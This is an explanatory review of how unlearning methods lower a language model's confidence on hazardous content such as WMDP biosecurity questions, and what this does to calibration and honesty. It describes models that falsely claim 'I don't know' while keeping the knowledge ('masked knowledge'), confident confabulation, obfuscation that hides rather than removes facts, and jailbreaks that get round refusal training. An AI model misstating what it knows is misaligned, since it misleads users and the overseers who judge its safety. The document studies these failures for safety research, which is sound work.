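# Lowering a language model's confidence on hazardous content, and what it costs in calibration and honesty

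## What confidence, calibration and honesty mean in a language model

A large language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. These probabilities roughly indicate how confident the model is in an answer, and most research on them tries to make that indication more accurate. Confidence suppression, by contrast, is training or steering meant to lower a model's confidence on chosen content, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, without changing anything else. It is unclear whether everything else does stay the same, whether the model starts to state falsehoods confidently, and whether suppression causes errors in monitoring systems that use a model's uncertainty to decide which answers a person should check.

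Developers have a practical reason to lower a model's confidence on hazardous content. They already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that attackers can get round this training with adversarial prompts, known as jailbreaks. They propose unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked the chosen knowledge, leaving little of use for a successful jailbreak to extract. They acknowledge that much of this knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Many unlearning methods work partly by making the model less sure of its original answers, so unlearning overlaps heavily with lowering confidence.

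One of the test sets used throughout this research is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and the preprint has 4,157. They test knowledge that leads to, closely relates to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, but leave out the most sensitive details. A low score therefore suggests but does not prove that a model lacks those details too.

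*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), which contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (the forget set) while keeping the others (the retain set). Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere, and researchers can compare the result with a second model that never trained on the forget set.

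### From scores to probabilities

For each possible next token the model computes a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to one. For example, if there are only three candidates, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to all three would not change the probabilities. Training can therefore make a model less sure of an answer by lowering that answer's score or by raising the scores of other candidates.

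Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidate tokens. It equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. In the example it is 0.76 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 if all three tokens were equally likely. Halving all the scores before applying softmax changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 and raises the entropy to 1.31 bits, but the same token is still the most likely. A model can therefore become much less confident and still give the same answer, at least when the software always picks the most likely token.

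Low entropy means that a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs, which may be false. High entropy can also mislead, because the model may be splitting its probability between two wordings of the same fact. Researchers often handle differences in wording with semantic entropy, which they calculate by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring the spread over the groups.

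### Where researchers read confidence

Confidence is the probability a model gives its own answer, and researchers measure it in three ways. The most direct is to use the model's output probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, this is the softmax probability of the chosen option. For a longer answer, the probabilities of many tokens have to be combined, and there are several methods for this. The second measure is stated confidence, which is what the model writes, in words or as a number, when asked how sure it is. The third uses the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to estimate from these numbers roughly the chance that the answer is right.

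The confidence a model states often differs from the probability it assigns to its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 models answer classification questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the softmax probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the reason is that models trained to follow instructions tend to score near the top of the scale on both measures, which leaves little variation to correlate.

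Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with probes in five fairly small Qwen2.5 models and found a correlation of 0.086. The models' stated confidence also didn't match their choices. Out of 15,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The models were then offered a bet on the same questions, in which they gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and got nothing for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher.

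*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 study of models that make forecasts, found a well-calibrated signal in the models' internal states that their stated probabilities distort. It describes overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge, which comes close to treating the internal reading as the true one. But Ghosh and colleagues' probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other, not whether they were right. On factual recall, in 9 of 11 comparisons, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became useful, so some of what looks like self-knowledge may only reflect the wording of the question.

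*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that disagree on whether a model's stated confidence or its output probability is better calibrated, and shows that the result can change with the measuring procedure even when the answers stay the same. A claim that training lowered a model's confidence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence fell.

### Calibration and its two usual scores

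A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two standard calibration scores. Lower is better on both.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

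ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighting each group Bₘ by |Bₘ|/N, where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in the group and N is the total number of answers. For example, a hypothetical model gives twenty answers. It gives ten with 0.9 confidence and gets nine right, so the gap is zero. It gives the other ten with 0.6 confidence and gets three right, so the gap is 0.3. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

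The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), calculated without grouping the answers. For the same twenty answers, it is 0.195.

In this example the model is overconfident, which is the focus of most of the literature, but underconfidence is also miscalibration. If training lowers the model's confidence in the first ten answers from 0.9 to 0.5 and nine of them are still right, the gap in that group rises from 0 to 0.4 and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.25. ECE uses the absolute size of the gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Assessing confidence suppression therefore requires measuring accuracy as well. A model that picks the right option on 25% of four-option questions, with a confidence of 0.25, is guessing and is perfectly calibrated. If it picks the right option 70% of the time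 at the same confidence, the gap is 0.45.

Another weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. If the invented model had given all twenty answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, because twelve of them are right. The Brier score partly corrects for this, and would rise to 0.24.

The same thing happens with real models. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, after rescaling, had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The stated figures were mostly close to the average accuracy. Without rescaling, stated confidence can be very poorly calibrated. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where it got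 under 7% of its answers right. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.661, compared with 0.075 for a probe on its internal states that was trained on a different set of questions.

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. People who use the answers may well prefer one direction of error to the other. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that confident errors are especially harmful because they lead people to make bad decisions with confidence. But they also see a drawback in withholding an answer, since a doctor can use "60% condition A, though B is possible" more readily than "I don't know".

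### Not knowing, declining and denying

Low confidence matters mostly because of how it affects a model's behavior, and three situations are easy to confuse. A model may lack the information needed to answer. It may have the information and openly decline to give it ("I can't help with that"). Or it may have the information and reply that it doesn't.

Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, and refusal means declining because answering is not allowed. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses "abstention" for both, on the reasonable ground that a system should decline if a question has no answer, the model is too unsure, or an answer would do harm. The narrower usage is safer when discussing confidence suppression, where the main problem is that training can make refusal look like abstention.

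A model that does not know an answer may confabulate, giving a fluent false answer as if it knew it, instead of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of this to training and grading that reward guessing. Under plain right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. However, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that a model that learns to write "I don't know" may start to withhold things it does know.

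In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measure the risk that a model will decline questions it can answer. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training that it now declines. The method needs the earlier model for comparison because a false "I don't know" can match a true one word for word. Another way to tell them apart is to change the form of the question. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined a method that trains models to answer "I don't know" on hazardous topics. The models often declined to answer open questions but still did well on the multiple-choice questions in WMDP's biology section. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge.

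Changing a model's confidence directly can also make it decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers, one of them correct, and a fifth option for declining. They told it to decline if no answer was clearly correct. Without removing any facts from the model, they then steered it by adding to its internal states a pattern taken from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between the real answers and the option to decline, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

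### Two views of honesty

Is a model with suppressed confidence dishonest? The answer depends a good deal on the definition.

On one view, a model is honest when its statements match its beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. To avoid the question of whether models really have beliefs, they treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief. They then ask again under a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, and compare the new answer with that belief. A false answer that matches the belief counts as inaccurate rather than dishonest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

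On the other, stricter view, an honest model must recognise and admit the limits of its knowledge, and express what it does know faithfully and consistently. Li and colleagues treat this as the most widely accepted definition of honesty, and Gu and colleagues apply it to unlearning. By their standard, a model is dishonest about forgotten content if it confidently reconstructs that content, invents a substitute, or declines at first but answers when asked again.

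The views differ on confabulation. If a model has truly lost its knowledge of a virus and makes up a plausible answer, it has not lied by Ren and colleagues' definition, because it holds no contrary belief. Gu and colleagues would call it dishonest, and they consider an invented answer more misleading than open uncertainty.

A false "I don't know" fits the first definition of a lie fairly well, because it contradicts what the model can be shown to know, but it would be counted as evasion rather than lying under MASK's scoring. It also violates the requirement of faithful expression. The rejection rate that Gu and colleagues report counts any explicit refusal or statement of uncertainty, whether or not the model still has the knowledge, so they need a separate accuracy test to tell these cases apart. An open refusal such as "I won't answer that" is less of a problem, because it makes no claim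 about what the model knows and can be true whatever the model's confidence is.

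## How training lowers confidence, and what the mathematics predicts

Most unlearning methods train a model towards two goals at once:

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

A loss is a number that training is designed to reduce. The forget loss changes the model's behavior on the forget set, the retain loss keeps its behavior steady on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common retain losses. One continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other penalizes the model if its predictions on that set drift from those of a frozen copy. The methods below differ mainly in the forget loss, which largely determines how the model's confidence changes.

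### Pushing the right answer down

Ordinary training minimizes −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the answer y after the question x. Gradient ascent instead minimizes log p(y | x) on the forget set, so every step makes the original answer less likely.

Suppose that training could adjust the scores of the candidate tokens directly. A gradient ascent step of size η would lower the score of the right answer by η(1 − p), where p is its current probability, and raise the score of every other token i by ηpᵢ. The tokens that were already likely would therefore gain the most probability. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.70 and its rivals have 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, one step with η = 1 changes these to about 0.60, 0.28, 0.06 and 0.06. The runner-up gains about eight of the ten percentage points that the right answer loses.

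*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and proves that the most likely of the other outputs will gain probability. The effect gets stronger as the penalized answer becomes less likely. Suppose the right answer has already fallen to 0.01 and the wrong answers have 0.60, 0.20 and 0.19. Another step of the same size lowers the right answer by less than one percentage point, but it raises the leading wrong answer to 0.70 and cuts the others to 0.16 and 0.15. Entropy falls from 0.99 to 0.84 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, equal to about 1.44 bits). If training went on long enough, nearly all the probability would end up on one wrong answer. *SPS* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. In a real network, the scores depend on shared weights and can't move independently, so the arithmetic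 describes only a tendency.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The logarithm of p falls without limit as p approaches zero, and the push on the right answer's score grows along the way. Models trained like this for too long tend to break down altogether. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers NPO as a simple fix. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half:

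L_NPO = −(2/β) × log σ(−β log(p / p_ref))

Here p is the current probability of the forget-set answer, p_ref is its probability in the original model, σ is the logistic function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), and β is a positive setting. With r = p / p_ref, the loss simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + r^β). The loss shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely, and it can't go below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound, which holds for any finite β, with making training more stable.

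NPO multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start of training. Once training has lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.70 to 0.01, this factor is about 0.03 if β is 1, so training nearly stops. If β is 0.1, the factor is still 0.79, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The brake also depends on which model serves as the reference. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to forget TOFU's invented authors in small batches, and after each batch they made the newly unlearned model the reference. The model's usefulness on everything else fell to almost nothing within a few batches. Keeping the original model as the reference prevented this, but it requires storing a model that still has the knowledge.

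### Less probable is not less certain

Neither gradient ascent nor NPO specifies which answers should replace the right one. The table shows four possible states of a model on a four-option question, with the right answer listed first. In the last three columns, lower values better satisfy the training objective.

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Gradient ascent loss | NPO loss (β = 1) | Distance from an even spread |
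|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 (before training) | 0.94 | −0.36 | 1.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | −4.61 | 0.03 | 1.22 |
| 0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.14 | −4.61 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0.61 | 0 |

Under both methods, a model that is 97% sure of one falsehood gets the same loss as a model that splits its confidence among three. Both methods also give the confident falsehood a lower loss than an even guess. Which state the model reaches depends on details that the loss doesn't measure, such as a small initial lead for one of the wrong answers. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to the whole family of methods, arguing that the suppressed probability may move to another specific token, such as a close synonym, and leave the prediction as peaked as before.

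Yuan and colleagues lower the model's confidence by training its predictions toward a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a vocabulary of K tokens, it equals log K − H, where H is the entropy of the prediction, so minimizing the loss maximizes entropy. They apply it to every token of both the question and the answer. They want the model to imitate a network with random weights, which contains no information about the forget set and so can't leak any. Because the loss can't fall below zero, the method avoids the runaway behavior of gradient ascent.

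Entropy maximization worked quite well in a test on 20 real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, could give a lot of information about. It scored higher on forgetting than gradient ascent and NPO, and all three methods had the same retain loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's usefulness on questions about other people fell from 0.61 to 0.49 with entropy maximization, to 0.24 with gradient ascent and to 0.21 with NPO.

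Still, a network with random weights is an odd model of ignorance. Someone who has never heard of an author knows that the answer to "where was she born?" is a place, while a uniform distribution over the vocabulary gives a comma the same chance as Paris. Zhai and colleagues therefore flatten only the leading candidates, and only at the first few tokens of each sensitive passage:

L_local = (1/K) × Σ (zᵢ − m)²

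The sum runs over the K tokens that the original model scored highest, zᵢ is a token's current score, and m is the common value towards which all the scores move. With K = 1 the model became useless, which Zhai and colleagues attributed to probability shifting to synonyms. Results levelled off at about K = 5,000, and treating more than the first three tokens added almost nothing. They also tried a value of m that corresponds to a uniform distribution, found it too strict, and settled on the average score across the vocabulary. Even so, 5,000 equally likely candidates have an entropy of 8.5 nats, probably far more than that of a model only guessing between plausible towns.

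Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) set a more careful target in *What Should LLMs Forget*. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the last word gives away the fact, and they argue that the model's prediction there should match that of a model retrained without the forget set. They have no such model, so they use invented facts to stand in for facts a model has never learned, and find that the model's predictions have much higher entropy on these than on memorized facts. They then train the model with reinforcement learning. On forget-set questions, it receives a reward of −1 for tokens that carry the knowledge and +1 for tokens that belong to a refusal, and an extra term maximizes entropy at the knowledge-carrying positions.

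The extra term does not follow closely from the observation. The model's entropy on invented facts gives a specific level to aim for, but the term keeps rewarding higher entropy after the model has passed that level.

### Scrambling the internal states

RMU changes a model's internal states and lets the outputs follow. Li and colleagues wanted to leave the model with a novice's knowledge of hazardous subjects. In the first version of their method, they pushed its states on hazardous text along directions meant to represent the absence of knowledge about a keyword, such as "penetration testing". RMU uses a random direction instead:

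L_RMU = E‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α × E‖h(x_R) − h_frozen(x_R)‖²

Here h(x_F) is the model's internal state at a chosen layer when it processes hazardous text, and h(x_R) is the state for harmless text. The vector u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training, and the coefficient c sets the length of the target. E is the average over examples, and α weights the second term, which keeps the model's states on harmless text close to those of a frozen copy.

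Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied RMU at the seventh layer of Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, it fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. They also tried to prove why the method works, arguing that steering reduces the model's confidence in its tokens.

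The proof assumes that steering has succeeded. On a hazardous prompt, the state of every token at the chosen layer equals c·u + ε, where ε is a small error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance η in every direction. The words of the prompt then matter only through ε. The remaining layers, written as a function g, transform this state, and a matrix W turns the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Since ε is small, Dang and colleagues replace g with its straight-line approximation around c·u:

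scores ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

J is the matrix of slopes of g at c·u. A linear function of normally distributed noise is also normally distributed, so the scores follow a normal distribution with mean W g(c·u) and covariance η W J Jᵀ Wᵀ. Dang and colleagues treat this randomness as a sign of low confidence, which would explain the wrong or nonsensical answers.

That last step doesn't follow. The mean, W g(c·u), is a fixed list of scores, the same for every hazardous prompt. If one token scores far above the rest, the model will produce it with near certainty on every such prompt. The variance in the proof measures how scores change from one prompt to another, while confidence depends on how the scores of different tokens compare within a single prompt. Larger random differences between those scores make a prediction more confident. If noise gives four tokens scores of 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2,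 the leading token has a probability of 0.38. With ten times as much noise, its probability is 0.98, so the model would give arbitrary answers with high confidence.

The argument about the coefficient c has a similar problem. Dang and colleagues reason that a larger c makes the scores more random, because the variance of c·u is c² times the variance of u. But training uses a single draw of u, so c·u is a constant in any one trained model. The coefficient can change the spread of the scores only by changing J, and they acknowledge that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis. What c does in practice is clearer:

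- As c rose, the model's states on hazardous text lined up more closely with u, as a second derivation had predicted. WMDP accuracy fell further, but a large c also did serious damage to MMLU scores.
- With c = 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 on. States in the later layers were already longer than 6.5, and training didn't shrink them.
- Adaptive RMU, their improved version, makes the target a multiple of each state's original length. At layer 7 it reduced biology accuracy to 23.7%, with MMLU at 55.0%.

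To check the claim about confidence, they had the models generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest raw score at every step. These scores were lower and more tightly bunched after RMU. But probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the experiment does not show whether the model became less sure of its output. The tight bunching is more consistent with all hazardous prompts ending up near one point than with the scores being highly random.

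In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, a later paper from the same group, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) connect RMU with gradient ascent. They model steering as small random noise with mean zero, added to the internal state, and find that it raises the expected loss on the original text by μ/2 times the total curvature of the loss, where μ is the variance of the noise. This result assumes that the loss curves upwards around the state and that the noise is small with no preferred direction, whereas RMU moves states a long way in one direction. If the result also holds for RMU, then RMU, like gradient ascent, makes the original text less likely without determining what replaces it. They conclude that unlearning methods hide knowledge more than they erase it. The model learns to associate words from the forget set with the scrambled state, so one such word in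 a harmless question can spoil the answer.

### Teaching a different answer

Other methods specify where the probability should go by training the model on a replacement answer. One trains the model to say "I don't know" by minimizing −log p(r | q), where q is a question from the forget set and r is a reply drawn at random from a list of a hundred such phrases. A variant uses DPO, with the reply as the preferred answer and the original answer as the rejected one.

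This training may not make the model's output probabilities less certain. If it succeeds, the model begins one of the listed replies with high probability, so its words express doubt while its predictions are concentrated. Yuan and colleagues also observed that the training had little effect on the probability of each token in the original answer, given the tokens before it. That would help explain the masked knowledge that Gu and colleagues found in models trained to decline.

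The reply also tends to spread, because questions in the retain set look much like those in the forget set. In Yuan and colleagues' test on real people, the standard versions of this training scored zero for usefulness on other people. (The score is a harmonic mean, so one component near zero is enough to sink it.) They added a loss on the retain set that favors the true answer y over the refusal r:

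L_AP = −(1/β) × log σ(−β log(p(r | x) / p(y | x)))

It pushes hardest when the refusal is gaining on the answer, and usefulness came out at 0.53.

Counterfactual tuning trains a model to replace its original answer with a false one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, give its objective as minimizing −log p(ã | q), where ã is an invented answer. The loss is lowest when p(ã | q) is 1, so the method deliberately trains the model to be confident in a falsehood, a result that gradient ascent may produce by accident. Some versions train on whole invented passages instead of invented answers.

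Inconsistent training data weakens the effect. If the data gives k different false answers to one question equally often, the model does best by giving each a probability of 1/k, and this distribution has an entropy of log k. Ye and colleagues found many such contradictions, including passages that place Stephen King's birth in Beijing and others that place it in Tokyo. They also compared the weight changes that training on different passages would produce. These changes opposed each other in nearly half the pairs of invented passages, but in fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones.

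Ye and colleagues think this is a main reason why counterfactual tuning does so much collateral damage. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a basic version lost 1.3 points of accuracy on unrelated knowledge for each point of forgetting, while gradient ascent lost 0.28. More careful data removes the contradictions and reduces the damage, but takes more computing. A model also becomes most confident in falsehoods when they are consistent, and Ye and colleagues report more fabrication on unrelated subjects too.

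*CiPO* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model itself generates a false answer to each forget-set question, then a line of reasoning that leads to it. The stated ideal is what the model would say if it had never learned the information. Such a model might give a specific false answer and justify it, but it might also hesitate or decline to answer. Choosing between these responses requires deciding how confident a model should be about something it has forgotten.

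### How sure should the model be?

A model's confidence on forgotten content could match the accuracy of its current answers, the accuracy that someone could still recover from it, or the confidence of a model that never had the knowledge. These three targets can differ a lot. A model that guesses on four-option questions with 25% confidence is calibrated in the ordinary sense. But if rewording the questions or a little retraining brings its accuracy back to 60%, then 25% is much too low for what the model still contains. A model retrained without the hazardous material might score 35% by using general biology to rule out implausible options, and be about 35% confident, or it might be wrong and very confident.

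A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the model's confidence to match its current accuracy, but a developer who treats low confidence as evidence that dangerous knowledge is gone needs it to match what an attacker could recover. Most formal definitions of unlearning use a model retrained without the data to be forgotten as the standard.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, put this in terms of entropy. Let D be the training data and F a fact in it, such as Wilhelm Wattenbach's birth in Rantzau. Unlearning has succeeded if the model's entropy over possible answers is about the same as it would be after training on D without F:

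H(answer | question; D) ≈ H(answer | question; D without F)

The alternative, called obfuscation, adds misleading facts to hide the true one. It moves probability from the true answer to a limited set of distractors, so entropy should stay below that of a model that never learned the fact. The true fact is still in the model, and a question that rules out the distractors may bring it back. After training with one such method, a model that gave wrong birthplaces in open answers still picked the right one from five options 36.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

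Sun and colleagues give a convincing reason not to accept low accuracy alone, but their argument is weaker as a definition of unlearning. Two models can have the same entropy even if one still favors the true answer and the other favors a different one. Their method trains the model towards equal probabilities for all the options of a multiple-choice question. It reached an entropy of 1.61 nats, the maximum for five options, against 1.10 for the obfuscation method. Their definition doesn't require the maximum, however. They concede that a person's name may suggest a nationality, so a model that had never heard of Wattenbach would probably lean towards a German town. They also take refusal as a sign of true unlearning, although they adjusted the training until the model refused. And they see no sharp boundary between obfuscation and removal, since adding unlimited distractors would amount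 to removal.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that the retrained model is a usable standard. Retraining a large model is too expensive for most researchers, and nobody can reliably find every passage in the training data that bears on a subject. The retrained model's behavior is also unpredictable. TOFU does supply a small-scale version of such a model, and Yuan and colleagues asked it about authors who were absent from its training data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classed 74% of the answers as hallucinations. A perfect imitation of this reference model would therefore confabulate on most of these questions. It might pass the unlearning test but still be dishonest under the stricter of the two views of honesty.

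That is a good argument against copying the reference model's answers, but a weaker one against using the reference to limit how much uncertainty training adds. *LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) develops the second idea for image classifiers, which tend to be overconfident on pictures they have memorized. When a classifier is made to forget a picture of a cat, *LoTUS* aims to remove only the details specific to that picture, such as an unusual fur pattern, and to keep general information about cats. The classifier should end up as uncertain about the forgotten picture as it is about cat pictures it has never seen, and no more.

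Entropy of this kind is hard to estimate, so LoTUS uses accuracy as a substitute. Training should continue until accuracy on the forget set equals the original model's accuracy on unseen pictures. In each round the method sets a temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax:

τ = exp(α × (accuracy on forget set − accuracy on unseen set))

In this formula, α controls the scaling, and a value of 2 worked best. If accuracy is 98% on the forget set and 80% on unseen pictures, τ is about 1.43, which flattens the probabilities that the model learns to copy. If training overshoots and accuracy on the forget set drops to 70%, τ is about 0.82, which sharpens them. Temperature alone rarely changes the top answer, so the method also adds random noise to the scores. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, four accuracy measures differed from those of a retrained model by an average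 of 1.25 percentage points, compared with 1.75 for the best rival methods.

Spartalis and colleagues justify the substitute with Fano's inequality, a result in information theory which implies that high uncertainty forces a high error rate. The substitute is imperfect because a high error rate doesn't imply high uncertainty, and a model can reach the target accuracy by being confidently wrong. The flattening, rather than the accuracy target, makes this unlikely.

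Overshooting is a practical problem because unusually low confidence can reveal what a developer tried to hide. Zhai and colleagues' results with Llama-3.1-8B show how this could happen in a language model. They measured how often the model gave forget-set text a higher probability than comparable text it had never seen, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.36 for the retrained model and 0.14 after their entropy method. The forgotten text had become less likely than ordinary unfamiliar text, which they accept as a tradeoff for strong suppression.

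This kind of cap is hard to set for hazardous knowledge. LoTUS assumes that the forget set is only part of a category and that unseen examples from the same category are available for comparison. A developer who wants to remove most of what a model knows about enhancing viruses is closer to deleting the whole category, and Spartalis and colleagues state that their main equation fails in that case and a modified method is needed. Invented facts like those of Xu and colleagues could provide the comparison, but someone would have to write plausible false virology as difficult as real virology.

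## Experiments on the suppressed content: ignorance, refusal or invention

A model whose original answer has become unlikely may instead say that it doesn't know, decline to answer for some other reason, invent an answer or produce gibberish. Most forget losses don't determine which of these it does, so researchers have to question the trained models to find out.

Gu and colleagues did this for nine unlearning methods, using WMDP's biology questions. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B and repeated some tests on a second model, which they call Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. One method trains the model to say "I don't know" and adds a loss, designed by Yuan and colleagues, to keep this reply from spreading to other questions. RMU and its variant BLUR scramble the model's internal states, while entropy maximization flattens its predictions. The remaining five are gradient ascent,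 NPO and close relatives of the two.

### How often models admit ignorance

Gu and colleagues asked the models roughly 1,200 open-ended questions, with and without a reminder to refuse when unsure. The rejection rate is the share of replies in which a program found a phrase such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer". After each refusal, they asked the model, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The two-round rate is the share of all questions on which the model refused and then stood by its refusal. The table gives both rates for Zephyr-7B. ReVa is a remedy that Gu and colleagues propose.

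| Training | Refused at first (%) | Refused in both rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 |
| Entropy maximization | 3.58 | 3.10 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41 | 26.17 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 |

RMU lowers accuracy on these questions almost to the level of guessing, yet hardly any of the model's replies are admissions of ignorance. Refusals did not rise when the knowledge became unavailable. The share of replies flagged as refusals fell from 1.85% to 1.36%, but that is a difference of only about six questions. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, because the program Gu and colleagues used to detect refusals wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies when they checked it against another language model's judgments.

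In one example, when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of its risks to the heart, the RMU model made up a description of the drug and the NPO model repeated abnormal tokens. Gu and colleagues don't report how often the models invented answers overall. The 98.64% of the RMU model's replies not counted as rejections could include correct answers, hedged guesses and nonsense as well as invented ones.

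More surprisingly, entropy maximization raised the rejection rate by less than two percentage points, although it is the most direct form of confidence suppression among the nine methods. Making the model's predictions less certain did little to make it express uncertainty in its answers.

Sun and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with a related method. They made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget ten people with Wikipedia pages, two at a time, by training it to assign equal probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. The training data contained no refusals, but the model went on to decline 92.72% of open questions about these people. A Qwen2.5 model declined 88.17%. NPO produced no refusals. WHP+, an obfuscation method, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name substituted in. Its refusal rate was 9.23%, and it also led to invented facts, such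 as that the Italian Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City.

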